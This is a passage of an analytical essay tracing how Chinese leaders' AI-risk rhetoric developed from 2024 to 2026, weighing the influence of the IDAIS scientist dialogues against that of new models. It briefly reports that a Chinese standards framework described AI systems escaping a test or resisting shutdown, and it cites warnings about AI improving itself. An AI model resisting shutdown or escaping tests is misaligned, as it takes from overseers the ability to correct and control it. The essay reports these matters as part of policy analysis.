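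Li's red line resembles the political kind, because it specifies no behaviour, test or consequence. A testable red line might forbid any model that can copy itself to another computer without permission, and name the test that a developer has to run. Chinese officials can write a measurable limit when they want one, as the farmland rule shows. The Ditchley signatories had not said where their lines lay either, but they had said that a system that crossed one should be shut down immediately.

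There is still a modest case that the Ditchley dialogue influenced Premier Li's remark. The main official texts on AI up to then do not use "red line", and Li used it eleven weeks after the scientists did. But officials use the term so often that Li or an aide could easily have chosen it unprompted, and Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative had already made the point about human control. Government analysts also had other foreign sources. In December 2023 CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, published a white paper that discussed loss of control of AI and cited Anthropic and a United Nations advisory body on other severe risks.

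Li's remark may have influenced the dialogues. Xue Lan and Fu Ying, the two participants closest to government, first signed an IDAIS statement in March 2024, when the subject was red lines. Premier Li had already used that term in public, so Fu, a former vice foreign minister, could sign without going beyond what officials had said.

The term did not become common among leaders. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024), the official summary of Li's speech at the World AI Conference that July, begins with a 2018 letter from Xi about AI's "new momentum" for the economy. A ministers' roundtable at the same conference discussed safety "bottom lines", a milder term.

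### An earlier warning at the United Nations

Before the scientists first met, China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council on 18 July 2023 that countries must keep AI from becoming "a runaway wild horse". MIRI quotes him as asking for "risk warning and response mechanisms", for assurance that "risks beyond human control do not occur", and for people to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

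A Chinese diplomat had therefore spoken about warning, response, human control and shutdown three months before Ditchley. This makes later official warnings weaker evidence of the dialogues' influence, including warnings that go further than the bland formula about keeping AI under human control.

Scientists may still have influenced Zhang. In a briefing that month, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. Zeng had signed two Western open letters on AI risk that spring, but joined the IDAIS discussions only in September 2024. If Zhang's speech drew on Zeng, a Chinese scientist in touch with foreign colleagues carried the idea to a diplomat, but the dialogues played no part.

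China's later work at the UN focused more on access to AI than on its dangers. In March 2024 it co-sponsored an American resolution on trustworthy AI, and in July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries develop their AI capabilities. In September, Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented a plan for providing that help.

Chinese diplomats have also used the language of control to criticise American companies. TASS, the Russian state news agency, quotes a diplomat named Zhang on American chatbots that encouraged teenagers to kill themselves, and on the man who used ChatGPT to plan the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025. Zhang warned that "uncontrolled development" could end in disaster for civilisation and contrasted this with China's early safety requirements. These cases suit a government that wants to look more responsible than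 the United States, but they involve chatbots giving people harmful help and have little to do with the scientists' fear that a system might escape its operators' control.

### Brakes and a gray rhino

Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang went to Davos a year after Li. Ding is one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest body, and heads the Party's commission on science and technology. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier urges tech innovations for global benefit* (2025) records that on 21 January 2025 he too spoke about AI risk in an answer, this time to the forum's founder, Klaus Schwab.

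Geopolitechs has a fuller translation of the answer. Ding compared AI to a car on a highway and said that without good brakes "we cannot confidently step on the accelerator". He warned that if countries competed without restraint, "gray rhino" risks would soon follow. He cited the UN's record on nuclear and biological security as a model, and hoped that AI would be Ali Baba's cave and not Pandora's box.

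A gray rhino is a large, likely and obvious danger that people ignore. The American writer Michele Wucker popularised the term in a 2016 book. Chinese state media applied it to financial risks the next year, and Xi used it in a speech to senior officials in 2019. So the term entered Party language from a foreign business bestseller. Concordia AI notes that top officials rarely call a specific risk a gray rhino, and that regulators took concrete action after earlier uses in finance. It also notes that Ding was the first to apply the term to international competition over AI.

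Ding used the rhino to describe competition between countries, not the behaviour of AI systems. His wording resembles the Ditchley signatories' request that governments rein in reckless competition, but the resemblance may come from an interpreter's choice of words. Ding says "reckless competition" in the English that MIRI takes from a video of the event, while Xinhua's translators chose "disorderly" and Geopolitechs chose "uncontrolled". "Disorderly competition" (无序竞争) is a stock phrase that Chinese economic regulators apply to price wars.

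The argument also helps Beijing in its dispute with Washington, because if rivalry is the main danger, a country that withholds chips from others makes the world less safe. Concordia AI notes that the warning is consistent with China's criticism of American export controls, but thinks it also shows real concern.

Five weeks later Xie Feng, the ambassador to Washington, used Ding's images in a speech. Xie's *Consolidate the foundation and build more bridges* (2025) is the text of a video address to students at Duke University and the University of North Carolina on 28 February, which the foreign ministry posted on 1 March. Xie told them that AI "could open 'Pandora's box'" and that unchecked global competition "could bring 'gray rhinos'". In the previous sentence, he had asked for "deep seeking" instead of a technological blockade, a pun on the name of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Most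 of the speech was about tariffs, Taiwan and exchanges between the two peoples. Xie was repeating the line that Ding had set, so their remarks count as one Chinese warning about AI rather than two.

Between the two speeches, Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing attended the AI Action Summit in Paris as Xi's special representative. China had sent only a vice minister to Bletchley. Zhang made a mild call for countries to cooperate to promote development while keeping AI secure. The strong proposals in Paris came from the professors of CnAISDA.

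### Shanghai, July 2025

Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference on 26 July 2025. Concordia AI, whose staff were in the hall, reports that Li acknowledged growing attention to AI's risks and argued that people should always control the technology. Its account does not include the red line from Davos. Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025) reports that he called for an urgent global consensus on balancing development and security. The government did not publish the full text. The official summary resembled the previous year's except for the proposal for a world AI cooperation organisation. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) treats that proposal as the main news.

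Zheng Nanning, the computer scientist who had lectured the Politburo in April, gave the more striking speech that day. He described a shift from systems that follow a model to systems that understand a goal, make plans and work with other AI agents. On his one slide about safety, he warned about AI that controls its own training and argued that AI was already beginning to improve itself. He added that a company or country that rushed AI into use might gain a temporary advantage but would probably weaken human oversight.

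Zheng had not spoken publicly about the dangers of the most advanced systems before this speech. The scientists had finished their fourth meeting in the same city the previous day, and self-improvement had been on their list of red lines since March 2024. But Gao Wen had made the argument about self-improvement in Chinese in 2021, and Zheng had followed the field for decades, so he may already have known it. The speech makes it more plausible that he mentioned the subject to the Politburo, but doesn't prove it, because he could have read, talked to colleagues and changed his mind in the three months between the two.

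Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, had meetings that week with Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary, and Long Teng, the vice minister of science and technology. These are the best-documented contacts between a dialogue scientist and Chinese officials. Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, and Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, joined Hinton and Yao for the meeting with Chen.

The official summaries of both meetings are bland. Chen said that Shanghai was "coordinating development with safety", and the visitors agreed that progress "must be balanced with safety". Long said China attached great importance to both development and safety. Hinton told Long that AI "poses multiple safety risks and must remain under human control". Neither summary names any of those risks. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control, because he spoke about it in public all week, but the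 summaries do not confirm this. They also do not record what the officials asked or whether they offered to do anything.

The one sentence on control attributed to Hinton is close to the wording of the 2021 ethical norms. He may well have used those words, or an official may have put his remarks into familiar language for the record. Either way, a later speech by Long or Chen about human control would not be evidence that Hinton had persuaded them.

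Chen did not need IDAIS to meet these people, because he was president of Tsinghua University from 2012 to 2015, when Yao was already a prominent professor there. Such links are probably the scientists' best route to the leadership, and they predate the dialogues and don't depend on them.

A less prominent workshop at the conference, on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI, may have mattered more for what came later. Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment, two Tsinghua centres and two groups at Oxford held the workshop and let participants use what they heard but not say who had said it. Fourteen months later the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

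### Xi on loss of control

According to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing for DigiChina, Xi Jinping first raised the danger of "loss of control" (失控) at a Politburo study session in January 2026, while discussing future technologies in general. His speech at the World AI Conference on 17 July was the first time he is known to have applied the term specifically to AI.

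Near the end of his speech, published in full in Chinese and English as *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), Xi said that the faster AI advances, the more firmly people must hold it to a good purpose, the more precisely governments must regulate it, and the more promptly they must improve "measures to forestall loss of control". He did not say who might lose control of what. MIRI reads the phrase as a warning that AI could escape human control. Arcesati also thinks it probably refers to misbehaving systems, but doubts that Xi means the danger that worries Western researchers. The day before the speech, an essay in the Party's main theoretical journal had defined human control more broadly, to include people keeping their own judgment.

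Nearly everything else Xi said about risk has a Chinese source.

| Words in the speech | Translation | Earlier source |
|---|---|---|
| 始终处于人类控制之下 | always under human control | The ethical norms of 2021; the Global AI Governance Initiative |
| 技术监测、风险预警、应急响应 | technological monitoring, early warning for risks, emergency response | The Politburo session of April 2025 |
| 安全、可靠、可控 | safe, reliable and controllable | Xi at the Politburo in 2018 |
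| 内生和衍生风险 | inherent and secondary risks | Categories of risk in TC260's Framework 2.0 |
| 防范失控 | forestall loss of control | A governing principle of Framework 2.0 |

The last two rows suggest that language from the standards committee, TC260, had reached the head of state, much as the expert committee's wording on human control did in 2023. If the scientists influenced this speech, they most likely did so indirectly, by helping to persuade someone at TC260 to take loss of control seriously.

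The speech uses the phrase "safety bottom line" (安全底线), which the official translators rendered as "line of security", but it contains no red line and sets no threshold that would trigger a warning. Xi's most concrete promise about early warning was that China would help 30 countries use an AI system that predicts dangerous storms. Immediately after mentioning human control, he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a familiar complaint about American restrictions.

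### Talks between the two governments

American and Chinese officials met to discuss AI in May 2024. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China at the White House under Biden, said in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing, annoyed by export controls, was at first unreceptive to the idea. In his view, it later agreed because the world expected the two powers to show leadership and because talking had few downsides. His account matches the signalling explanation and comes from someone who took part on the American side, but he could only infer what Beijing was thinking.

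Donald Trump's administration then dropped the subject, and senior figures mocked it. Gewirtz believes that Mythos, a model from Anthropic, changed their minds in the spring of 2026. The company briefed the government on what the model could do, especially in cyberattacks, and officials saw that dangerous abilities already existed. Matt Sheehan, also speaking to ChinaTalk, thought it was the American side that was putting AI on the agenda for the coming summit with Xi. Singer (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that previous dialogues had failed but this one could be different.

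Trump and Xi met in Beijing in mid-May. Trump said afterwards that they had discussed "standard guardrails", a phrase Gizmodo found too generic to mean much. The Next Web reported that officials were considering regular talks on AI risk but had no schedule, working group or signed text. By July the plan was firmer. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) described an agreement to start new talks on AI safety and quoted former American officials who wanted them partly so that Washington could learn about China's progress and weaknesses.

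The first session of the China-US dialogue on AI took place in September, during trade negotiations in the United States. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), commerce ministry spokesman He Yadong announced it alongside tariff reductions and plans for councils on trade and investment. Two days later, at the end of Xi's state visit, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported an agreement to hold a regular dialogue on "AI-related risks and benefits", with the next round in November, and to open a communication channel for AI-related incidents. On 29 September, Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported a spokesperson's statement that China would continue the exchanges.

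The setting is a reason for caution about motives. In July, Sheehan (2026) had warned in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* against a dialogue in which China offers more safety in return for easier access to chips, arguing that nobody does serious safety work as a favour to another country. The commerce ministry's role does not prove that such a bargain was under discussion, but it does mean that the officials present also had tariffs to discuss, and that AI safety could become one more item to trade.

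The incident channel is closer to what the scientists had asked for than anything in the speeches. At Ditchley they wanted governments to track AI incidents, and at Venice they wanted national authorities to work together on reporting them. Several institutions involved in Track II talks had discussed crisis coordination in Shanghai. But the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, and diplomats would have thought of one for AI anyway. Sheehan, a well-informed participant in such talks, had said in May that he had "very low expectations" of a hotline, so the governments went further than he expected.

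### New models or the dialogues?

By 2026 officials could learn about dangerous AI from the products themselves. This is a simpler explanation for much of that year's activity than any statement by scientists. It fits the revival of government talks especially well, because the Trump administration had ignored the dialogues for over a year and changed course within weeks of hearing about Mythos.

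It fits the Chinese speeches less well. Xi spoke of loss of control in January, before Mythos was in the news, and TC260 had made it a principle the previous September. Mythos alarmed people mainly because of what criminals or foreign spies might do with it, but Xi's July speech mentioned neither cyberattacks nor any particular model or incident. TC260 reacted to events more openly than Xi did. Its Framework 3.0, published that September, described cases of AI systems that had escaped a test or resisted shutdown.

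Sheehan found Chinese officials divided about Mythos. Some of his contacts said Beijing saw it as another cyber problem of a kind it had managed for years. Others said officials were "pretty shook" and wanted to talk. When he had asked people involved in Framework 2.0 about its safety passages, they had told him the subject was on the agenda but they did not yet know what they thought. Both new models and advisers with a ready-made proposal are likely to have a large effect on a bureaucracy that is still undecided.

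On Sheehan's account, Chinese leaders would have paid more attention to AI safety around 2026 regardless of what the scientists had signed, because the Party is repeating with AI a sequence it followed with the internet. From 2021 to 2023 it brought AI's political effects under control with rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots. It then campaigned to spread AI through the economy. Officials turned to side effects only after that, beginning in April 2026 with rules on human-like chatbots that may harm children or cause addiction.

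The models also influenced the dialogues. The IDAIS scientists wrote their London statement, which emphasized misuse, at about the time Anthropic was briefing officials on Mythos. When a Chinese text from later that year resembles the statement, the most likely reason is that both reflect the same news.

The scientists could still matter, because even if an alarming new model gets a leader's attention, someone has to tell the drafters what to write. Sheehan also credits groups inside China that keep raising safety with officials, with some success. One example is a new working group on technical standards for AI safety. Its leader, Zhou Bowen, heads the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-hosted the IDAIS meeting in 2025.

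### Speeches abroad and at home

If the warnings were mainly a diplomatic signal, officials would give them to foreign audiences but not to Chinese ones. Officials partly followed this pattern in 2024 and early 2025.

| Period | To foreign audiences | To Chinese audiences |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Li at Davos: a red line for AI | Third Plenum: oversight systems to ensure AI safety |
| January to April 2025 | Ding and Xie: a gray rhino, Pandora's box | Politburo: AI grouped with disasters and food safety, then "unprecedented" risks; the premier's annual work report does not address AI safety |
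| 2026 | Xi at the World AI Conference: measures against loss of control | Xi at the Politburo in January: loss of control of future technologies |

The premier's work report of March 2025 is the best evidence for the signalling explanation. The report, which sets the government's priorities for the year, promoted large models and robots but did not address their safety. An official who had helped draft it discussed AI safety at a press conference, but in the context of international governance.

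But the other domestic texts are more specific than the speeches abroad, because Chinese officials need to know which agency does what. Ding used vivid images of a rhinoceros and a car, which suit an audience at Davos. On 28 February, the date of Xie's speech to the American students, the Politburo discussed AI as a matter of public safety. Three days earlier, the government had told officials to monitor AI for emergencies.

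In 2026 the difference nearly disappeared. Xi used the strongest term behind closed doors six months before he used it with a foreign audience. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group told DigiChina that Xi had also spent more time than usual on AI safety at a national science conference a few days before the Shanghai speech. The Shanghai speech was meant for both Chinese and foreign audiences. Arcesati points out that outsiders had previously known Xi's fullest remarks on AI only from summaries of Politburo sessions.

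Regulators' next actions will be better evidence than more speeches. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects the Shanghai address to lead to more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish. Such rules would cost those companies money and slow down the open models that have won China so many foreign users. A government would not normally accept these losses just to make a good impression.
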